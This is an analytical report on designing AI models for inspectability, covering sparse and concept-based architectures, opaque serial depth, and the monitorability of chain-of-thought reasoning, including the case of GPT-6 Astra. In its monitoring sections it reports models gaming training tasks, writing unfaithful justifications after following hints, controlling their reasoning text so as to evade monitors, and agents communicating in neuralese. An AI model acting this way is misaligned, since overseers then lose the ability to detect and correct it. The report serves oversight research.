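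By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable. They also tested two models from Drori, both trained on simple stories. One has sparse inner layers and a dense output layer, which loses less performance than making the whole model sparse. About 10% of its nonzero weights were interpretable, compared with 1.5% for Drori's dense model with the same architecture and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another small dense model.

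Sparse training therefore helped a lot, and a mixed design kept much of the benefit. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The percentages also depend heavily on which language model writes the rules. On a less strict measure, changing the rule writer shifted them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules seldom depend on tokens more than two or three positions away, so they cannot describe, for example, a weight that matters only inside an unfinished quotation. They also describe when a weight matters, not what it does, so an auditor who knew that a weight mattered at the word "import" would still have to find out whether it was doing anything wrong there.

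Later work has still used small models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports readable circuits for concrete ideas in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. The model's neurons track grammar, the state of a character and simple storytelling conventions, among other things. A model of that size cannot reason abstractly or hold knowledge of the world, so the experiment cannot show whether circuits for these abilities would be readable.

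### Routing outputs through named concepts

Guide Labs has built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, by making only its last step readable. The company trained the model, which has about 8 billion weights, on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes how the model works.

Before training, the company's software labelled over a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts, which cover subjects, tone and other qualities. Most of the model consists of the usual transformer layers, although it fills in blocks of 64 tokens in any order instead of writing strictly from left to right. In an ordinary model, the last layer's activations go straight to the output stage, which gives a score to every token that could come next. In Steerling-8B, they first pass through a concept module, which rewrites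 them as a sum:

activations = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

The known concepts are the 33,000 with labels, and the model discovers about 100,000 others during training. The remainder is whatever these concepts don't capture. Because the output stage only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one score.

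Guide Labs measures how much of the output the concepts account for by dividing their contribution by the total, ignoring plus and minus signs. For example, if known concepts contribute 3 points to a token's score, discovered concepts 5 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 8/9, or 89%. By the company's own measurements, the average share was 85% after the main stage of training, 88% after a second stage and 89% after it had tuned the model to follow instructions.

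The ratio is less impressive than it sounds because it counts known, labelled concepts together with discovered ones, so it can be high even if the labelled ones contribute little. About three quarters of the concepts are discovered, and someone has to work out what they mean after training, as with a sparse autoencoder. Some are easy to recognise. Adebayo mentions one for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages.

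The remainder also matters more than its share suggests. Madsen and colleagues compared designs with and without it, and kept it because leaving it out reduced ability too much. However, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model, reported that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several tests.

A larger problem is that the module holds only about 4% of the model's weights. The other 96% are mostly in layers as hard to read as those of any other model. A user can learn that the concept of tenancy law raised the score of the word "landlord", but not how the earlier layers computed that tenancy law was relevant. If the model were planning to deceive the user, the planning could take place in those earlier layers. The module adds about as much overhead as test circuitry adds to a chip, but a scan chain reaches the memory elements throughout a chip.

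The concepts affect the model's output, because the scores are sums of their contributions. A comment on an online forum, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any real effect on its decisions. The objection is partly right, because a concept may not match its label. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model can learn to use a labelled concept to carry other information, which researchers call leakage. To prevent this, they often replaced the model's concepts with the correct labels during the main stage of training. They phased this out in the second stage, because correct labels aren't available when the model is in use.

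The researchers checked the labels by asking a language model to compare each concept's name with the words that the concept made more likely. The average rating was 3.8 out of 5, so the labels are informative, but many are probably imprecise. Tuning the model to follow instructions nearly doubled the measured overlap between known and discovered concepts, from 1.5 to 2.9 on the company's scale, and the researchers aren't sure why. Later training could therefore undo some of the readability a developer built in, and a one-off inspection would miss this.

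### Changing outputs and tracing them to training data

If a concept's label is accurate, strengthening the concept should make the model write about it. This did not work well at first. After the main stage of training, about a third of the concepts that Madsen and colleagues tested never became active, however strongly they tried to activate them. When a concept did appear, the writing got worse. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the concept's presence with the quality of the writing, the method scored 1.02, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16.

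The researchers then trained the model to respond to such changes, and its score rose to 1.15, a clear improvement that only matched the earlier result from prompting. Adebayo makes a stronger claim, that suppressing concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than training on 10,000 labelled examples produced. This result would be useful to developers if others could reproduce it.

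The company also advertises that users can trace outputs to the training data that "drove" them. The model searches for training passages that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues say in the technical report that this does not show which passages caused the output. Such a search could help an auditor find suspicious data, though it could also be used with an ordinary model.

### How Steerling-8B compares with ordinary models

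The company says Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. The table gives average scores, in percent, from the technical report. Scores for the base versions cover seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Scores for the versions tuned to follow instructions cover six tests, some of them harder.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
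|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The claim is fair for the base version, which scores about 11% below the average of the six other models. But people mostly use tuned models, and the tuned version scores 26% below the average of the five models it was compared with. The comparison models are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025, and far smaller than today's leading models.

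The other models had different training data, and usually much more of it, so these gaps do not measure the concept module's effect on scores. Guide Labs' main training data, for example, had too little mathematics and code. The company also used a training schedule that it later found had damaged the model's general knowledge. Both problems would have lowered the model's scores even without the concept module.

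A better test compares models that differ only in the module. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using several amounts of computing power and including some standard left-to-right models. They conclude that the module adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls this a "fixed tax". Their conclusion is plausible because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows. The module makes up 89% of a model with 10 million weights and 4% of Steerling-8B, and would make up less than 1% of a leading model.

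However, the measurements are too uncertain to settle the matter. The researchers fitted a curve to estimate the lowest loss each design could reach with unlimited computing. For left-to-right models, the estimate was 1.86 without the module and 1.19 with it. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that the module eventually makes models better, which is hard to believe. The researchers think the module harms the smallest models so much that larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. The estimate with the module also has a wide margin of error, from about 0.5 to 1.6. Using small models, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close, but a curve that fits at 8 billion weights may not fit at a hundred times that size.

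No outside group seems to have published a test of Steerling-8B, so all these scores and percentages come from its developer, Guide Labs. The company has released the base model's weights and code, so others could check most of these results. The most useful experiment would be an auditing game like those run on ordinary models. Researchers would plant the same hidden behaviour in Steerling-8B and in a comparable ordinary model, then see whether auditors found it more often in Steerling-8B. The experiments on sparse models did not include an auditing game either. They show that developers can make parts of a model easier to read, but they do not yet show that this helps anyone catch a model misbehaving.

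### Older and alternative designs

Long before these experiments, in the 1980s, statisticians built readable models that added up a separate curve for each input, so that anyone could plot what each input did. These were too simple for language. In 2020, researchers introduced concept bottlenecks, which force a network to base its answer only on named concepts. This often made answers less accurate, because the network could no longer use information that had no name. Later versions let some unnamed information through, as Steerling-8B does. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers replaced the usual function in a model's neurons with one called the softmax linear unit. More neurons then responded to a single recognisable concept, and the model predicted text about as well as before. Backpack models, introduced in 2023, store several meanings for each word and predict text by adding them up in varying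 proportions, which may be too simple where meanings interact.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the designs into five families. Sparse models, concept-based models and Backpack models each belong to a different family. A fourth consists of models whose individual operations are easy to understand mathematically. In Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, for example, each connection is a curve that people can plot. These networks tend to need more computing, and as they grow they become harder to train and perform worse than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues also list training that limits how many tokens an attention head can draw on.

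The fifth family may be the easiest for developers to adopt. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Developers already use this design because it saves computing. But they usually train the model to spread work evenly among the experts, so an expert may not specialise in a recognisable subject. Researchers have tried simplifying the experts, assigning them to particular tasks or languages, and dividing a layer into hundreds of thousands of very small experts. If one of these methods worked at full scale, a rule could require developers to change how they divide up a model they would have built anyway.

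Gao and colleagues report that researchers have tested most readable designs only at small or moderate scale, and that the field has no accepted measure of how readable a model is. Researchers usually measure something easier, such as the number of nonzero weights or the size of a circuit, but a model can score well on those measures while its neurons each still respond to several unrelated things.

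## Models that do their reasoning in readable text

The readable designs in the last section exist only in small and medium-sized models. Leading models already produce a chain of thought, so developers can build partly inspectable models just by keeping it, as long as it stays informative. Whether it does depends partly on the model's architecture.

### Why a transformer has to write things down

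Suppose a model has to apply 200 operations to a number, each to the result of the one before. Suppose also that it has 60 layers and that each layer can carry out one operation, although real layers don't divide up their work so neatly. After one pass, the model has completed 60 operations, and the result is in its top layer's activations. The next pass starts at the bottom layer, which cannot read those activations.

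The model therefore has to write its result as text that it can read on the next pass. If it writes out three intermediate results, it can finish in four passes. A longer prompt would not help, because extra tokens let the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. This is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory.

Scan divides a chip's work in a similar way. Only gates lie between one readable flip-flop and the next, so engineers never have to work out what happened over several clock ticks. But a scan chain shifts out every stored bit, whereas a token carries only a tiny part of what the model has computed. Choosing one token out of 50,000 conveys less than 16 bits, while the top layer of a large model holds thousands of numbers.

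### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind quantified this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They break a model's computation into operations with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count how many have to happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then add the four sums in pairs, then add the last two sums. They chose this method over counting layers, which would be simpler, because it is unclear what should count as a layer when designs differ.

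They then mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through one of these points. The same calculation can be laid out in many ways, so the formal definition uses the shallowest:

depth = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute the same result, of the longest path through the circuit

The definition excludes enormous circuits, because a table listing the answer to every possible question would make any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so published figures are upper bounds on depth.

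Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies its function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and applies its function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, which takes 3 steps.

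The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Suppose the network runs ten times, each time starting from the previous result. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if the network has to write each result as readable text before reusing it, but it is 90 if the network feeds the raw activation straight back in. The network does the same amount of arithmetic either way, but in the second case nobody can read anything between the start and the finish.

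For Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary transformer from Google, the researchers calculated a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. At the longest text the model accepts, the total is 11,662. If the same model carried its reasoning forward as activations for 1,000 passes, the bound would be about 11.7 million. The table shows how depth grows in different designs, leaving out constant factors. L is the number of layers, D the number of activations in each, T the number of tokens and K the number of reasoning steps.

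| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Layers that pass activations from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning carried in activations | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Lasting memory made of activations | no limit |

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it in steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if people can't read what it passes from one step to the next, but at only 1.1 times if they can.

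*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting a model's text as readable if three conditions hold. The model must have learned to produce the text by imitating material that people understand, its vocabulary must not have gained symbols that people don't understand, and nobody may have altered the model to treat the words as a code for something else. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training plan can apply this rule before training starts, which is one reason Redwood Research wants companies to report opaque serial depth.

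The rule makes the measure easier to use but narrower. A model's chain of thought still counts as readable even if ordinary training turns it into gibberish. A low depth therefore shows that long reasoning has to pass through text, but not that anyone can follow the text. The measured depth can also be too high. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the large figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to long sequences of trivial operations, and they consider this a flaw in their definition.

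### What the 2025 position paper asked for

In July 2025, a position paper by Korbak and colleagues made a modest case for reading models' chains of thought. It argued that this would miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, but was promising enough to study and to use alongside other methods. Its authors included employees of the three leading American developers, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed the paper.

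In the paper's examples from practice, models that exploited flaws in their training tasks had often written phrases such as "Let's hack" beforehand. Researchers had also used chains of thought to find bugs in their tests and to notice when a model suspected it was being tested. But the paper did not establish how much of this openness came from a need to write out the reasoning and how much from habit, which a model could lose.

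They named four things that could make the text less informative. One is more reinforcement learning, since rewarding right answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in clear English. Another is training on the chain of thought itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite. A third is indirect pressure, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasing answers may also change its reasoning. The fourth is a new architecture that lets the model reason without writing. A rule about architecture would address only the fourth.

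The authors advised developers to measure monitorability and take it into account, and gave examples of how to do so. A developer that chose an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might explain the decision in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. The authors also said a developer could accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour.

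The position paper did not recommend showing chains of thought to the public, because companies might then train models to make the text look presentable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not recommend it either, for the same reason. The forum is more specific than the paper about architecture. It advises that, until interpretability methods can provide similar insight, developers should prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else equal.

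### How latent reasoning and recurrent depth work

In the simplest kind of latent reasoning, a model replaces its written steps with activations:

1. The model reads the prompt in the usual way.
2. After a marker that opens the reasoning, it computes the activations of its top layer. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds these activations to the bottom layer as the next input.
3. It repeats this for a number of steps.
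4. After a closing marker, it writes the answer in ordinary tokens.

Developers can train a model that already reasons in text to reason without writing out the steps. In a method called CODI, for example, one model learns to solve problems with and without written steps, and training pushes its activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

Recurrent depth puts the loop inside the production of a single token. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer:

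depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

For a model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations in each and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the 60 layers twice gives 10,320, the same as for an ordinary model with 120 layers. So a looped model need not be deeper than one without loops, and it still writes a token after every few loops. The worry is that a developer can easily add more loops, since they require no new weights. Among models with published weights, depth has grown so slowly that Sheffield and colleagues equate even a doubling with years of ordinary progress. They know of no model with published weights that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000.

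Hashim explains that looping lets a developer get better performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Latent reasoning mainly saves time, because a model can carry far more information in its activations than in a word, so it needs fewer steps.

The gain in ability is less certain. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared versions of a small model on school maths problems. The version that answered immediately got 25.5% right, and the one that wrote out its reasoning got 61.9%. Two versions with latent reasoning got about 56%, keeping more than four fifths of the gain from written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the version that answered immediately did best, at 68.3%, and the one that wrote out its reasoning did worst, at 62.9%.

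Results are better for systems in which several models work together. *This secret language that only AI understands is worrying insiders* (Scribner, 2026) cites a July 2026 study of experimental AI agents that exchanged activations instead of text. These agents finished tasks four times faster than agents that used words and were up to 14.6% more accurate.

### Monitoring latent reasoning

The study by Ferreira and colleagues, published in August 2026, aimed mainly to compare how well monitors could detect a model's reliance on a hint when it reasoned in text and when it reasoned in activations. The researchers gave a model each question twice, once with an added remark such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think", and counted it as relying on the hint if the remark changed its answer to the suggested one. They used correct answers as hints. With wrong hints,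 a monitor could have detected the reliance from the answer alone, because a model would seldom reach the same wrong answer by itself.

Not all the models relied on hints at first, so the researchers trained them to do so to varying degrees. They then trained two kinds of monitor on labelled examples. One read the model's text or, for latent reasoning, a rough translation made by matching the activations to the nearest words in the model's vocabulary. The other was a classifier that used activations recorded as the model gave its answer.

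Each score in the table is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen case of reliance as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. "Familiar" questions came from the same collection as the monitor's training examples, and "new" ones from a different collection. CODI and SIM-CoT are methods of training latent reasoning. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each latent step back into text.

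| Task and kind of reasoning | Text, familiar | Text, new | Activations, familiar | Activations, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, written | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Maths, latent (CODI) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Maths, latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Common sense, written | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Common sense, latent (CODI) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Common sense, latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

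Written reasoning helped the monitors in maths because a model's answer differed from the last line of its working in 79% of cases where it relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other cases. Such contradictions were rarer on common-sense questions, since a model can write plausible reasons for almost any option.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. This fits their results on familiar questions, but on new common-sense questions the monitors' scores for latent reasoning fell a long way, in one case almost to the level of guessing.

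The monitors also had labelled examples of the behaviour they were looking for, which auditors often lack. An ordinary language model with no special training scored about 0.88 on the familiar maths problems from the written reasoning alone. The study has no monitor for latent reasoning that works without labelled examples, and an auditor who does not know what to look for needs one. The study also used a very small model, with about 1 billion weights, and did not include recurrent depth. Its results make a complete loss of oversight look less likely if models stop writing out their reasoning, provided that examiners can see the activations, but they are weak evidence about the largest models.

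### The report about Astra and OpenAI's reply

The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. Hashim says the outlet's source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development". Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who co-wrote Redwood's paper on depth, said that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, responded by swearing.

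Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to the same statement. On the day of the report, the company also promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" for Astra, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* noted.

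If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far shallower than a model that does all its reasoning in activations, and it still has to write out long reasoning. But comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the increase in depth, because Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. OpenAI has published neither figure, so outsiders cannot check.

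Some critics worried mainly about the precedent, regardless of the depth. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka was less alarmed. He pointed out that looping is an old technique and, according to Sify, thought its connection to Astra's less visible reasoning was much weaker than some headlines suggested.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, confirmed that monitorability was lower than in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details and calls the decrease "substantial".

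OpenAI measured this with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier study by its researchers. A second AI model, the monitor, reads what Astra wrote or did and answers a question about it. The question may be whether a hint changed Astra's answer, which method Astra used on a problem that has only a few solutions, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The score combines two rates:

score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

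A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The earlier study found that a monitor did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but in a few tests it remained even when the two models' chains of thought were equally long. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra.

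The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could solve competition maths problems in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. It measured difficulty in minutes of working time and estimated the level at which each model would solve half the problems. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high if its training data had included some of the problems. When Astra did write out its reasoning, the institute could generally follow it, although the style was more compressed than Sol's and more of the phrases were unclear.

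Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than Sol. When OpenAI gave the models arbitrary instructions about it, such as to use only lowercase letters, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length chains and Sol in 16.1%. The text is less trustworthy as evidence if the model can control what it contains. OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, at least when testers told them to try.

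The system card does not establish whether recurrence caused these changes. Its discussion of monitorability mentions architecture only once, when OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the increase in control. That remark does not explain why Astra became so much better at solving problems without writing, which OpenAI says is correlated with the increase in control. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause, but they call the cause unclear. In November, they still described the looped design as something that some reporting suggested.

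Press coverage sometimes conflated these points. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, wrote that the model "does more thinking beyond human oversight". The institute's test supports the claim that Astra can do more in a single pass, but not that a new architecture is the reason.

OpenAI justified the release partly by reporting that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is harder to monitor. The company said it would not accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unstated limit unless it had new ways to show that its models behave well. If similar losses continued in future models, it expected soon to have much less confidence in its current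 ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Microsoft's warning

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in a blog post that AI safety measures could not wait. In a passage that Scribner quotes, Smith wrote that the leading laboratories were developing models that "are increasingly doing their reasoning internally", which made their inferences difficult to monitor. He also warned of AI agents that update themselves and communicate in a language people cannot understand. Microsoft's draft code of conduct prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems.

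The code is evidence that at least one large developer thinks it can state such a rule. The warning adds little to what was known about existing systems. As Scribner points out, researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments, but Smith did not say which agents had begun to use it or how common it was.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

The main objection to relying on chains of thought is that the text may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Ferreira and colleagues found that models answering common-sense questions often followed a hint and then gave plausible reasons for the answer. Similarly, in an OpenAI test with health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a justification that sounded independent of that opinion. Reading such text may make someone more confident than reading nothing would.

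Defenders of monitoring reply that this happens mostly when the model could have answered without writing, and that on longer tasks it has to do some of its real reasoning in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models had to write out their reasoning to do well, and struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. OpenAI found the same with Astra. When it told the model to work secretly on maths problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, a monitor that could see everything always noticed.

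This is a strong reply for long tasks, although the text may still omit the incriminating part of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, though they think many do, especially those that require planning to avoid detection.

Models are also becoming able to do more without writing. Astra's result on the maths problems was more than eight times Sol's, while the highest estimate from Sheffield and colleagues would make Astra about three times as deep as earlier models. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is based on minutes of mathematics and the second on steps in a circuit, but it suggests that models are learning to do more with each step as well as gaining steps. If so, a developer could keep using the standard transformer and still find, after a few generations, that its models needed to write less and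 less.

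## What inspectability costs developers and whether they would pay it unprompted

If models come to need less written reasoning, developers will have to give up some speed or ability to keep readable chains of thought, as they already would for sparse weights or a concept module. Each developer will weigh that loss against its own gain from inspectability, which may be much smaller than the gain to everyone else.

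### Putting the costs on one scale

Researchers report the cost of inspectable designs in different units, such as extra weights, extra training data or extra computing. Time is a useful common unit because developers compete to release the best model first. Suppose that leading developers' effective computing grows by a factor g each year, and that an inspectable model needs k times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability. A developer can match today's best ordinary model once its effective computing has grown k times, which takes

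delay in years = log k / log g

If g is 10, for example, a 10% overhead (k = 1.1) costs about two weeks and a hundredfold overhead costs two years.

Effective computing is the amount of computing a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency it gains from better algorithms and data. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency is harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that it grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Multiplying the two rates makes g, the yearly growth in effective computing, 50, with a range from 10 to 250. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower estimates of efficiency growth, of about three or four times a year, which would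 make g 15 to 20.

The value of k varies even more. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones. A newer design, the ParityTransformer, needs far less. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) estimate that one with 1.3 billion weights takes 8 to 14 times as much computing to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. Before the activations in each layer reach the main block of neurons, the model rewrites them as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. The neurons receive only these patterns, whereas a sparse autoencoder, which does something similar to a finished model, may find patterns that the model does not use. Storing the full list for every layer would take too much memory, so the model calculates each pattern from its position in the list.

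Most of the extra training time comes from slower learning. The ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took at least 1.2 times as long to process. The ratio could be quite different for a fully trained model, since 3 billion tokens is very little for a model of this size. Researchers could change the model's answers with fewer edits to its patterns than with a sparse autoencoder. But in an automatic test of how well people or tools could describe the patterns, the ParityTransformer scored 0.80, while two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89.

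The concept module in Steerling-8B holds about 4% of the model's weights, so it adds roughly 4% to the computation for each token. This figure is a minimum because it excludes any loss of ability and the work of labelling a trillion tokens.

| Design | Extra computing (k) | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 50 | Delay if g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept module | at least 1.04 | 6 days | 4 days | 3 days |
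| Any 10% overhead | 1.1 | 15 days | 9 days | 6 days |
| ParityTransformer | 8 to 14 | 11 to 14 months | 6 to 8 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 | 24 to 36 months | 14 to 21 months | 10 to 15 months |

A developer that always used the same method would stay behind by the same amount of time with each generation of models, because these delays do not add up.

The formula assumes, however, that the inspectable design gains as much from new algorithms and data as ordinary models do. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the recent gain, and better data should help any design. But some improvements depend on scale. Ho cites a study in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small experiments, and 26 times as efficient in experiments that used 30 times as much computing. If an inspectable design fell behind ordinary transformers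 in the same way, k would rise with every generation and the delay would grow.

The formula also leaves out the cost of running a model, which sparse weights multiply too. A developer that accepted a 14-month delay would still have to charge far more than its rivals or lose money on each answer.

### Whether there has to be a trade-off

Some researchers think developers often need not give up anything to make a model inspectable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to US senators, that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones for many important decisions. She distinguishes tabular data from raw data. Tabular data fits in a spreadsheet and is used to predict uncertain outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will commit a crime after release. Raw data includes images and speech,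 and is usually used for questions with definite answers, such as whether a photograph contains a chair.

Rudin says a model that fits on an index card can match deep learning on tabular data. One example is 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk that a critically ill patient will have a seizure. Doctors give the patient points for features of a brain recording, add them up and look up the total in a table. Another example is a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults. The organisers did not think an interpretable model could be accurate enough, so they asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Researchers later produced models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and fitted on an index card.

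Rudin cites mathematical proofs that link this result to uncertainty. For example, nobody can predict a default perfectly from a loan application, because the borrower may lose a job next year. When outcomes are uncertain, many different models get close to the best possible accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple.

Evidence from consumer lending is less clear than Rudin suggests. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) trained a complex credit-scoring model on more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 pieces of information about each. The model predicted defaults considerably better than a simple regression on a few variables. An unregulated lender using the complex model would have approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Switching to the simple model narrowed that gap by only 1 point. Keeping the complex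 model and checking a summary of it designed to reveal differences between groups nearly closed the gap. Rudin could fairly reply that a plain regression is a weak comparison, because newer methods find much better simple models. The study still shows that a regulator can sometimes achieve its goal without making the whole model readable.

Rudin's example for images is ProtoPNet, a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical birds of each species and adding up the scores. Rudin says that such networks can match opaque ones in computer vision, so the argument applies to images as well as to tables of data.

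The argument does not extend to language models. Rudin lists language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models. Predicting the next word in any text can require grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of tenancy law, and larger models keep getting better at it, so a simple model would perform far below what is achievable. A weaker version of the argument might still hold. Among the many large models of equal ability, some may be easier to read than others, and a developer might be able to find one cheaply. Steerling-8B is some evidence for this, but the experiments with sparse weights are evidence against it.

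### A hundredfold cost

Around 2020, an AI safety researcher debated online with another who had proposed training neural networks that divide into modules, so that people could work out what each module does. The critic argued that even if this research worked perfectly, a large network that people understood might cost 100 times as much as one they did not, which seemed "prohibitively expensive". The proposer agreed that a hundredfold increase was probably somewhat too expensive, but thought the estimate might be wrong.

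The critic admitted making up the number, then made a rough estimate that was much worse. Training an image classifier cost about $50. Researchers had spent around ten person-years trying to understand one, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Including the cost of collecting the images in the training cost might lower the ratio to about 5,000.

The cost of understanding a model might fall relative to the cost of training it as models grow. The two researchers estimated from published results that training cost rises with the number of weights to the power of 1.6, so a model with ten times as many weights would cost about 40 times as much to train. If the work of understanding it rose only tenfold, the ratio would fall by three quarters. The critic doubted this, because more capable models may use concepts that people lack, and small errors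 in describing each module can hide a serious problem in the whole model. But the critic supported the research, partly because it would lower the cost of a law against building powerful models that nobody understands.

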